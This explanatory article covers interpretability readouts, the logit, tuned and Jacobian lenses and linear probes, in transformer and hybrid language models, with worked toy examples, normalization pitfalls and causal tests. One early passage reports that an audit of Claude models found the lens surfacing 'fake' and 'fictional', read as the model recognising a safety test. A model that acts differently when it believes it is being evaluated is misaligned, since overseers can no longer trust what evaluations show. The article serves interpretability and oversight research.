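# Validity of the logit lens and other linear readouts in transformer and hybrid language models

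## What a linear readout reads, and what makes it valid

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The model has a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and after each layer it holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token. A linear readout turns such a vector into words or labels by multiplying it by a matrix. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network computes its output, use linear readouts to see what a model has computed partway through its layers, including information that never appears in its answer.

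Most of this work uses four readouts: the logit lens, the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens and the trained linear probe. Some safety claims now depend on them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens and used it to audit Anthropic's Claude models. In some safety evaluations the lens produced the words "fake" and "fictional", which the paper took as a sign that the model had recognised the test. Judging such a reading requires knowing what the vector holds, what the matrix does to it, and which claim the reading is supposed to support.

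### One token's path to a prediction

A competent model continues the prompt "The capital of the country where Marseille lies is" with "Paris". The obvious way to reach that answer is to first identify the country as France. France is here an intermediate concept, one that the model works out on the way to its answer but that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The prediction comes from the vector at the last token, "is". That vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for the token and uses in every context. Each layer then changes the vector in two steps. First, a token-mixing part, which is attention in most models, brings in information from earlier positions. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, transforms the information gathered at this one position. Both parts add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it. In *A Mathematical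 Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

In most current models, each of the two parts works on a copy of the vector rescaled to a standard size, an arrangement called pre-layer normalization. The stream itself stays unscaled until after the last layer, when the model normalizes it to make a prediction. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get one score per token, called the logit. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

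Write $h_\ell$ for the residual-stream vector after layer $\ell$, $L$ for the number of layers, $W_U$ for the unembedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what the token-mixing part and the MLP of layer $k$ add. Then

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k), \qquad \text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L).$$

The state at any layer is thus one term of the final state and has the same width, so applying the unembedding to a state from the middle of the stack is at least a defined operation. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a model with no layers, the unembedding acts directly on the embedding, and the model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

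John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the architecture does not guarantee in advance that the logit lens is valid. The later terms in the sum depend nonlinearly on $h_\ell$, so adding a vector $v$ to the stream at layer $\ell$ does not simply shift the final state by $v$. Every later layer receives a different input and adds something different. Even a network without residual connections can be written as the same kind of sum, with weight one on the last layer and zero on all the others. Hewitt grants that residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions in which additive changes carry through, and that methods built on this often work. The evidence for a method therefore has to come from testing that method.

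Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate therefore has no meaning by itself, and a readout has to supply the directions along which it measures. The unembedding supplies one direction per token. In models with a wide stream, though, they found that embeddings and unembeddings occupy only a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, leaving the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. Later layers can use information stored there even if it barely changes the logits when the unembedding is applied early. They also saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads cancel what earlier layers put into the stream, so some of what a layer adds may never reach the end.

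### Two ways of bringing in earlier tokens

The embedding of "is" contains nothing about Marseille. That information has to come from earlier positions, and it can enter only through the token-mixing part of a layer. Current models mix tokens in two ways.

A full-attention layer computes three vectors from each token's state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the comparisons into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values using those weights. Each earlier token keeps its own key and value, so the layer can still match "Marseille" ten thousand tokens later. The drawback is that the KV cache, which stores these keys and values, grows with the text.

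A linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, called its recurrent state. In Gated DeltaNet, the kind that matters most here, this state is one matrix per head. *Beyond K/V Caches* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the layer works in the Qwen3.5 models. A short convolution first blends the current token's features with those of the few preceding tokens and produces a query, a key and a value. The layer uses the key and value to update the matrix, with one learned gate controlling how fast old content decays and another controlling how strongly new content enters. The layer then uses the query to read from the updated matrix. Because the matrix does not grow, the layer cannot store every earlier token as a separate entry, and it cannot later retrieve information about Marseille that the matrix did not keep.

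Hybrid models combine the two, and the most common layout repeats a group of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. Sebastian Raschka, who documents the architectures of open models, traces this layout from Qwen3-Next, which has 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 attention layers, to the main Qwen3.5 line, where the 397-billion-parameter model repeats the group 15 times. Smaller versions keep the pattern. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 layers, according to the *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a speech model built on it. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, and *TokenGate* (2026) lists full attention at layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23, counting from 0. Marking the full-attention layers makes a plot of a readout against depth easier to interpret, because a jump at every fourth layer may be due to the layer type.

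Moonshot's Kimi models use Kimi Delta Attention, which *Kimi Linear* (Zhang et al., 2025) presents as an extension of Gated DeltaNet. It learns a separate decay rate for each feature channel. Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 69 of these layers and 24 softmax-attention layers (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). K3.1 Pro, which followed in November, keeps the 69 and uses sparse attention in the other 24. Other models use different ratios. Ling 2.5 has seven linear-attention layers for each attention layer, and Nemotron 3 Nano has six attention layers and 23 state-space layers, which also have a fixed-size memory.

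*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) presents a small hybrid, with 7 billion parameters, that may be the most convenient one for research on readouts. It is largely comparable to the earlier Olmo 3 7B, except that recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers replace the layers that attended only to a window of recent tokens. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* calls the two models almost identical apart from the architecture. Researchers can fit the same readout on both to see what the recurrent layers change.

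The same four readouts can be applied to a hybrid model without changing their definitions, because both kinds of layer add vectors of the same length to the same residual stream, and the model has a single unembedding at the end. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes DeltaNet and attention layers that each gate the outputs of their heads, join them, project the result back to the width of the model, and pass it to a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. This shared structure does not guarantee that the readouts are accurate in a hybrid model. A residual-stream readout also has no access to the recurrent state itself, only to what a layer has retrieved from it for the current token.

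The plain sum also has exceptions. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that Kimi K3 uses a mechanism called Attention Residuals, which lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all equally. The equation above would need changes to describe this model.

### The four readouts

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding directly to $h_\ell$, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens first passes the state through an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector), trained for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens replaces this map with a matrix, the average derivative of final states with respect to the state at that layer. Gurnee and colleagues computed this average over a thousand prompts, including effects on the current position and later ones. A linear probe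 doesn't use the vocabulary and instead learns from labelled examples to predict a label the researcher chooses.

| Readout | What the researcher trains | Training target | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | None | Which tokens would the model favour if it stopped at this layer? |
| Tuned lens | One affine map per layer | The model's own final distribution over tokens | Which final prediction can one already forecast from this state? |
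| Jacobian lens | Nothing; one matrix per layer comes from averaging derivatives | None | Which tokens does this state, on average over contexts, dispose the model to produce now or later? |
| Linear probe | A linear classifier or regression | Labels chosen by the researcher | Can a linear map recover this property from the state? |

The right-hand column matters more in practice than the formulas. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the logit lens and the tuned lens mainly estimate what a model is about to predict. A lens that scores well at this may not help someone who wants to know what the model is computing on the way to its prediction.

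### Three senses of validity

People call a readout valid in three senses, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. *Decodability* means that the information can be recovered from the state. *Output agreement* means that the readout matches the model's final prediction. Researchers measure this by how often the top tokens match, or by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Causal use* means that changing what the readout detects changes the model's behaviour as expected.

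Suppose the model has answered "Paris" to the question about Marseille, and a probe trained on country labels identifies France from the state at "is" in a middle layer. This is evidence of decodability, provided that the probe has learned to detect the country and not just French place names. Output agreement does not apply, because the probe makes no prediction about the next token. The result also does not establish causal use. The model may have associated Marseille directly with Paris, and France may be in the state as what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which no later layer uses.

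A tuned lens on the same state might return "Paris", which agrees perfectly with the model's output but reveals nothing about France. Gurnee and colleagues report that on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. The training target explains this well enough, since a map that turns every trace of France into "Paris" scores better than one that returns "France".

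A Jacobian lens might put "France" at the top. This fails the standard of output agreement, because the model does not go on to say "France", but it is the right result for someone interested in the intermediate concept. The relevant test for that purpose is causal. Gurnee and colleagues ran one on prompts that name the country, such as "the capital of France is". Over a band of intermediate layers, they measured how far the state points in the lens's directions for France and for China, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model then gave China's capital, and with the same swap it gave China's language and continent when the prompt asked for those. On 50 factual questions with an unspoken intermediate, this kind of swap moved the matching answer to first place in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did not in the other 30%, so causal use comes in degrees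 and has to be shown for each case.

The effect of a representation on the model's output can also vary with the task while the reading stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model four kinds of task using short passages whose language is evident but never named. The language's name appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often in all four, so the readings alone could not distinguish the tasks. They then swapped the name for that of another language in the lens's coordinates, in one example replacing Spanish with French. This changed the model's answer to French when the question was which language the Spanish passage was in, and changed its choice of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The comparison covers only eight passages, though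 the contrast between the tasks was nearly complete.

An empty reading can mean that the information is present in a form the readout does not capture. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a model continued text of fixed line width and broke its lines at about the right column, which requires keeping some track of length, yet no number appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the prompt asked for the character count of a line. Similarly, an intervention that has no effect does not prove that the model ignores what the readout found. Barez and colleagues warn that a redundant copy elsewhere in the network may preserve the behaviour.

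## Applying the logit lens and finding the layers where it fails

The logit lens is the cheapest of the four readouts, because it uses only matrices that the model already contains. A researcher runs a prompt through the model once, saves the residual-stream vector $h_\ell$ after every layer, and computes

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

for each saved vector. This gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every layer and token position. The usual display, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes it, is a heatmap of layers against positions, with the top token and one number, such as its probability or rank, in each cell. At the last layer the formula is the model's own output step, so that row has to match the model's real predictions. A mismatch there often means that the code normalized the state twice or not at all.

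### Choices in applying the formula

Published versions of the lens differ in how they normalize. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) and *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025), a toolkit for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, both use the model's final normalization. Barez and colleagues write the formula without normalization. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses the normalization at the point in the layer where the state is taken.

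The consequences are easiest to see with RMSNorm, the kind of normalization in the Qwen and Llama models:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the width of the stream, and $\gamma$ is a learned vector that multiplies each coordinate by its own weight. The division scales all logits by the same factor, so skipping it changes how confident the distribution looks but not the ranking of tokens. Skipping $\gamma$ can also change the ranking, because $\gamma$ scales coordinates by different amounts. The best default is to apply the final normalization, since the unembedding was trained on states that had passed through it.

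The next choice is which token position to read. The state at each position is used to predict the next token, so in the Marseille prompt a reading at "is" concerns the answer, while one at "Marseille" concerns what might follow that name. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked models whether a news article was real or fake, with A and B as the options. They put the article before the question so that the answer letter had to come right after the last token. They also varied which letter stood for "real", because models tend to prefer A regardless of the question.

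Each layer can also be read at several points. Wang's toolkit records the attention output, the residual stream between attention and the MLP, the MLP output, and the stream at the end of the layer. The attention and MLP outputs are additions to the stream rather than states of it, so they need the different treatment described below.

The last choice is what to report. The top token is easy to read but hides near misses, since a heatmap of top tokens leaves out the second-ranked token just as it leaves out the fifty-thousandth. Reporting the rank of a chosen token avoids this. If the answer comes from a short list, one can also compare only the tokens on that list. Singh and colleagues measured confidence over the whole vocabulary and over A and B alone, and the last-layer calibration errors they report differed by at most about 0.05 on all the large effects. Spelling variants can split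 a token's probability. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests whether open models can explain closed ones, therefore adds up the probabilities of nine variants of each answer, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE", when it scores a model's output.

The KL divergence compares whole distributions, but it is infinite whenever one distribution gives zero probability to a token with nonzero probability under the other. Rounding can produce such zeros. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports infinite values in the final layers of a Llama model and switches to ranks as a result.

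### The assumption of shared coordinates

The logit lens projects the state at every layer onto the unembedding's token directions. This makes sense only if intermediate states use the same coordinates as the final state. For example, the direction that represents "Paris" at the output must already represent "Paris" at layer $\ell$.

A toy model with a two-dimensional state and no normalization shows how the logit lens can disagree with the model's final prediction when later layers rotate the state. Its three tokens, A, B and C, have the unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). At a middle layer, the state is (2, 0.5), so the lens gives A a score of 2, B a score of 0.5 and C a score of −2.5. After the softmax, A has a probability of 81%. The later layers then rotate the state by 90 degrees, to (−0.5, 2). The model's actual scores are −0.5, 2 and −1.5, so it predicts B with a probability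 of 90%.

The middle layer already contained the information behind that prediction. Its first coordinate held the 2 that becomes B's score, but the unembedding ties that coordinate to A. The 81% does not reveal the error, because confidence depends partly on the length of the vector. The state (4, 1) points in the same direction, but the lens would give A 95%.

The blog post that introduced the lens, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), explains why the method need not work. A model could rotate its state at every layer without losing information or changing its predictions, yet its intermediate states would decode to nonsense. The post gives two reasons why trained models mostly avoid this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the state as it is, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few large ones.

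Belrose and colleagues found support for this gradual picture in Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. They skipped one layer at a time, passing the state on unchanged. Removing the first layer did serious damage, but removing any other barely raised the model's error. If neighbouring layers used very different coordinates, skipping one should have left the next with a state it could not use. The experiment shows that neighbouring layers use similar coordinates, but not that layer 5 and the last layer do, because small changes can add up over many layers.

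### Direct logit attribution

Sometimes the question is which layer raised a token's score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, direct logit attribution, which applies the unembedding to what a single layer adds instead of to the whole state. If $s$ is the root mean square of the final state $h_L$, the contribution of layer $k$ in a model with RMSNorm is

$$W_U\left(\gamma \odot \frac{a_k + m_k}{s}\right).$$

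Together with the embedding's, these contributions sum exactly to the final logits. The value of $s$ must come from the full final state, because normalizing each addition separately would scale even tiny ones up to standard size, and the contributions would no longer sum to the final logits.

In the toy model, the later layers turn (2, 0.5) into (−0.5, 2) by adding (−2.5, 1.5). Direct logit attribution therefore assigns them −2.5 for A, +1.5 for B and +1 for C. Adding these to the middle layer's scores correctly gives the model's output, but most of B's score is assigned to layers that only re-expressed information already in the state. The method identifies the layer that wrote along a token's direction, which may not be the layer that computed the answer.

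It also treats $s$ as fixed, which is true within a single run but not when comparing two runs. *Surrogate Fidelity* removed sentences from prompts and decomposed the resulting change in the model's preference for "true" over "false". The effect of the change in $s$ was 6.0 to 16.2% as large as the direct effect, and it worked in the opposite direction in about half of cases. An effect this small can be ignored when one layer contributes much more than the others, but not when two layers' contributions are close.

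### GPT-2, where the lens worked

Nostalgebraist applied the lens to GPT-2, mainly the version with 1.56 billion parameters and 48 layers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". The next layers gave shallow guesses, often words of the right part of speech, and later layers improved on them. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". The model's final prediction usually ranked near the top by the middle layers.

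Early readings almost never resembled the input token, even though the stream starts out as that token's embedding. After a single layer, the lens distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input. Two readers pointed out that this comparison used the KL divergence from the final output, which is not a distance, and suggested measuring against the input instead. Measured that way, the jump after the first layer was much smaller but still present, and input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000.

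Reading the logit lens only at the last position can make information seem to appear later in the network than it does. In one example, the prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" once and then repeated it up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens showed the word at that position only in the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word kept an unusually good rank through the earlier layers. The model had the word available the whole time and seems to have copied it to the last position late.

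### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, where it failed

The good results did not carry over to several later open models, as Belrose and colleagues documented in 2023. On part of a paper's abstract, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, even though nostalgebraist had already adapted this version to GPT-Neo by running each state through the model's last layer before decoding it. This result comes from one short text, so it is an example of the problem rather than a reliable estimate of where the lens fails.

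The measurement of bias is more reliable because it averages over many texts. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability that the lens gives each token with the average that the model's final layer gives. For an unbiased lens the two averages would match, even if individual readings were wrong. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, which means that the lens's average probability for a typical token the model produces is too low by a factor of about 16 to 32. By the same measure, Pythia 160M differs from Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times its size, by only 0.0068 bits.

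If the lens underestimates a token's probability at every middle layer, the token will appear to rise towards the final layers on any prompt, whether or not the later layers used any new evidence. A rise within a column of the heatmap is often read as the model changing its prediction, but the rise alone doesn't show this.

The logit lens failed in another way on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, its top token was often the input token, such as "is" for a prompt ending in "is".

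Belrose and colleagues also compared the covariance of the states at different layers, which shows how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduced two dimensions so large that they dominated the comparison. With those removed, the covariance drifted smoothly, and layers further apart differed more. Across the models they examined, it often changed sharply at the last layer. The smooth drift is consistent with the experiment with deleted layers, in which neighbouring layers were compatible. The sharp change is a bigger problem for the logit lens, because the lens interprets the states at every other layer in the last layer's coordinates.

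### Readings by depth in current transformers

These models are now of historical interest. In 2026 work on more recent transformers, the results are less extreme, but readings still become usable only in late layers.

Singh and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three collections of news articles. In the two models with 32 layers, accuracy was near zero until about layer 22 and then rose quickly. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, it rose at a similar relative depth. Undecided models guessing between A and B would score about 50%, so accuracy near zero means that neither letter was the top token. Singh and colleagues also report that the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word.

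*Surrogate Fidelity* used a stricter standard and measured when the whole distribution comes close to the final one. It used 500 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with four Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. In every model, the median divergence fell below 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) only in the last one to three layers. Prompts whose correct answer was "true" separated from those with "false" almost entirely in the second half of the network.

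| Model | Text | Criterion | Where the lens met it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 48 layers | Paper abstract | Final top token ranks near the top | Mostly by the middle layers | *interpreting GPT* |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B, 32 layers | Paper abstract | Top tokens are interpretable | Layer 21 | Belrose and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 32 layers | News articles | Correct letter ranks first | About layer 22 | Singh and colleagues |
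| Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 14B) and Llama-3.1-8B | BoolQ | Whole distribution within 0.1 nats | Last one to three layers | *Surrogate Fidelity* |

The last two rows are compatible, because the top token can settle well before the other probabilities do. Singh and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which confidence rose above accuracy once the answer had emerged and then fell in the final layers. They interpret this as the models correcting their own overconfidence. The final confidence comes from the model's actual output, but the earlier overconfidence exists only in the lens's probabilities, which, as in the toy model, can be high for reasons unrelated to the model's certainty.

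The depth also varies with the task. Barez and colleagues note that when a model has to continue a complex pattern from earlier in the text, the distribution may stay flat until the last few layers. A threshold such as "layer 22 of 32" therefore applies only to one model and one kind of prompt. None of the models in the table has linear-attention or state-space layers, so hybrids need their own measurements.

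### Recognizing the cause of a bad reading

When the coordinates differ, as in the toy model, the lens returns tokens unrelated to the text, sometimes with high probability. Sensible tokens appear rather suddenly at some later layer. For this reason, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used tuned lenses instead of the logit lens to follow predictions through four models, including Llama3-8B.

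A layer also gives poor readings when the model hasn't computed the answer yet. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, there is evidence that the coordinates caused the poor readings, because a trained correction recovered plausible tokens from layers where the logit lens could not. In other cases the cause is harder to identify. When *Surrogate Fidelity* removed a sentence from a prompt, the change in the state reached nearly its full size within the first tenth of the network. Yet the part of the change along the direction separating "true" from "false" stayed small for the first half, then grew between 10 and 100 times over the last 30% of layers. The change turned towards the direction that the unembedding reads, without getting larger overall. A change of coordinates would produce this pattern, but so would a model that processes the sentence early and only later computes how it bears on the question.

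Coordinates can also shift rather than rotate. If the later layers of the toy model add (0, 2) to every state, whatever the prompt, the lens misses this addition and so underrates B by 2 and overrates C by 2. Belrose and colleagues suggest that a network may come to rely on the average of what its later layers add as a constant of this kind. The same tokens then rank too high at a given layer on unrelated prompts. Averaging the lens's output at that layer over many texts reveals these tokens. A token that scores well above its average is more informative than one that merely ranks first.

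**Dimensions of very large magnitude.** In many models a few coordinates of the stream take values far larger than the rest, which researchers call massive activations or outlier dimensions. They affect the lens through the normalization. In a vector of 1,600 numbers, a single value of 8,000 brings the root mean square to at least 200, and an ordinary coordinate of 1 shrinks to 0.005 at most. In the extreme case where one coordinate $j$ outweighs all others, the logits become

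$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell) \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\;\gamma_j\,W_U[:,j],$$

where $W_U[:,j]$ is column $j$ of the unembedding. Nothing in this expression depends on the context except the sign. The lens then shows nearly the same list of tokens at every position that has the outlier, through a whole band of layers, and the list changes once a later layer cancels the large value.

The size of activation values varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In models with large values in the middle layers, one or two components accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, while the other models needed hundreds of components to account for that much.

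A low maximum doesn't rule out the problem, though. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that dimension 788 in Llama-3.1 holds 32% of the residual stream's variance at positions inside the text, but that the outlier was absent at the token where the model commits to its response. Whether outliers spoil a reading therefore has to be checked at the position being decoded. A simple test is to set the suspect coordinate to its average before decoding, without changing the model's own computation, and see whether the top tokens change. Deleting the coordinate from the running model would be a different experiment, and Belrose and colleagues cite work in which this badly damaged performance.

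The logit lens can fail because a state still encodes the input token, as happened in BLOOM and OPT-125M. This is easy to see in a heatmap because the row of readings repeats the prompt, with each token in its own column. A correct prediction of the token would appear one column to the left. The problem is harder to notice when the reading compares two answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* found that all five models already had a substantial preference between "true" and "false" before the first layer. The last token of every prompt was the same marker that opens the assistant's turn, so this preference could only reflect the marker's embedding. The paper advises treating the value as a baseline. A preference in the early layers deserves attention only if it differs between prompts.

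The logit lens can show only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that many important concepts take several tokens, a limitation that the basic Jacobian lens shares. GPT-2's "oregressive" was readable because the prompt had already supplied "aut". Without that context, a word fragment could belong to many words, and no fragment identifies a concept like "the user is testing me". A concept that takes several tokens may appear as loosely related words, as the first piece of a longer name, or not at all. Checking the ranks of several related tokens is more sensitive than reading only the top one, provided that the researcher picks the tokens before looking at the output.

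## Training a tuned lens for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for differences in coordinates between layers with an affine map learned separately for each layer. For layer $\ell$ the map consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, and the readout is

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate the state into the coordinates that the unembedding uses, and it can shrink an outlier dimension before normalization spreads its effect to the other dimensions. The constant $b_\ell$ represents what the later layers add on average. If $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

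### The training procedure

The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. The procedure for one layer is:

1. Run ordinary text through the model and record, at every token position, the state $h_\ell$ and the model's final distribution $p$.
2. Start with $A_\ell$ as the identity and $b_\ell$ as zero, and compute $q_\ell$.
3. Measure how far $q_\ell$ is from $p$, adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the average difference, and repeat with new text.

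The measure is the KL divergence from the model's distribution to the lens's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Because $p(v)$ weights each term, the lens incurs a large penalty when it assigns low probability to a token that has high probability under the model, and almost none for errors on tokens that have near-zero probability under the model.

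Training fits the lens to the model's prediction rather than to the token that actually comes next. If the model wrongly answers "Lyon", training pushes the lens towards "Lyon" as well. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning facts the model has not learned.

The toy model from the previous section shows what training can repair. Because its later layers rotate the state from (2, 0.5) to (−0.5, 2), the KL divergence from the model's distribution to the logit lens's is about 1.9 bits. The matrix

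$$A_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

performs the same rotation, so with this matrix the lens matches the model and the divergence falls to zero. If the later layers also add (0, 2) to every state, setting $b_\ell$ to (0, 2) accounts for that. A single example would not be enough to find this matrix, because many matrices send (2, 0.5) to (−0.5, 2). Training needs states that vary in every direction of the stream, which is why it uses millions of tokens.

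### Data, compute and size

Belrose and colleagues used text from the model's pretraining validation set when it was available, and kept a separate slice for evaluation. They trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, about 66 million tokens in total. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of sycophancy, uses the same objective and hardware. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained lenses for three models of roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens for each. This took about 8 GPU-hours per model on a single consumer card.

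For a stream of width $d$, each layer's map has $d^2 + d$ parameters. At a width of 4096, that is 16,781,312 per layer, or about 537 million for 32 layers, which take up roughly a gigabyte in 16-bit precision. Training a new unembedding for each layer instead would require about a billion parameters per layer with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. Belrose and colleagues found that this alternative also needed more training steps and larger batches, and often ended with worse predictions.

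Training a tuned lens takes little compute, but researchers often rely on published ones. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain et al., 2025) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens on three Llama models but left out the tuned lens for Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 because nobody had released one for those models.

Checking before training that the untrained lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer can reveal errors in the code. Billa's logit lens was 0.2% accurate on geography questions at the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the tuned lens raised this to 57.6%. Billa attributes the low accuracy to a normalization mismatch between layers, but no such mismatch can exist at the last layer, so double normalization in the code is a more likely explanation. A trained map can partly correct such an error and so hide it.

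### Perplexity, bias and transfer

Belrose and colleagues trained tuned lenses for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest at 20 billion parameters, and evaluated each on 16.4 million tokens. They mainly measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a prediction is about the real next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer in every Pythia model and in GPT-NeoX-20B, and its perplexity curves differed less between models. It largely removed the logit lens's bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B and produced plausible predictions for BLOOM. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applies the same method to recurrent models.

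These results show that the lens's outputs agree with the model's, which is what the training optimizes. The drop in bias in particular is nearly automatic, because $b_\ell$ can directly shift the lens's average prediction.

Belrose and colleagues applied the map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers and measured how much the prediction error rose. The increase was small between nearby layers and larger between layers whose states had less similar covariance, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between covariance similarity and the increase in error. This is consistent with coordinates that drift gradually with depth. Maps trained on layers with outlier dimensions did worse on layers without them than maps transferred in the opposite direction, so reusing a neighbouring layer's map is riskiest where outliers appear or disappear.

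A lens can also transfer from a base model to a fine-tuned version. Belrose and colleagues took the maps trained on LLaMA 13B and used them on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, with Vicuna's own unembedding. On general web text, the transferred lens's divergence from the model's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. This result comes from one pair of models from 2023 and may not hold for current models, which go through long reinforcement learning. Measuring the KL divergence on a sample of the new model's own conversations would show whether an old lens still fits.

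### Does the lens rely on what the model uses?

A trained readout can agree well with the model's output by relying on features that merely correlate with it. Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests to check for this.

**Causal basis extraction** finds the directions that matter most to the lens and then removes them from the model. For a direction $v$ at layer $\ell$, the test erases whatever the state holds along $v$ by setting that component to its average over a dataset. Setting it to zero instead could produce a state that the network never encounters. The influence of $v$ is the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after the erasure:

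$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\ell(h)\,\|\,q_\ell(h\text{ with }v\text{ erased})\big)\big].$$

An optimizer searches for the direction with the largest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then erase each direction in the model at all positions at once, run the later layers, and measure how much the model's output changes.

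At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction strongly affected the lens while barely affecting the model. But even the directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

The correlation is good evidence that this lens does not depend on leftover information that the model ignores. But it compares only the sizes of the effects, so the two influences could be equal even if erasing a direction made "Paris" more likely in the lens's output and less likely in the model's.

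**Stimulus-response alignment** therefore compares the direction of the changes. It takes the ten most influential directions at a layer and, at one token position, replaces the state's components along them with those from a randomly chosen other text. The stimulus $S_v$ is the resulting change in the lens's log-probability for token $v$, and the response $R_v$ is the change in the model's. After subtracting the weighted average from each, the test computes

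$$\mathrm{sim}(S,R) = \frac{\sum_v w_v S_v R_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v w_v S_v^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v w_v R_v^2}},$$

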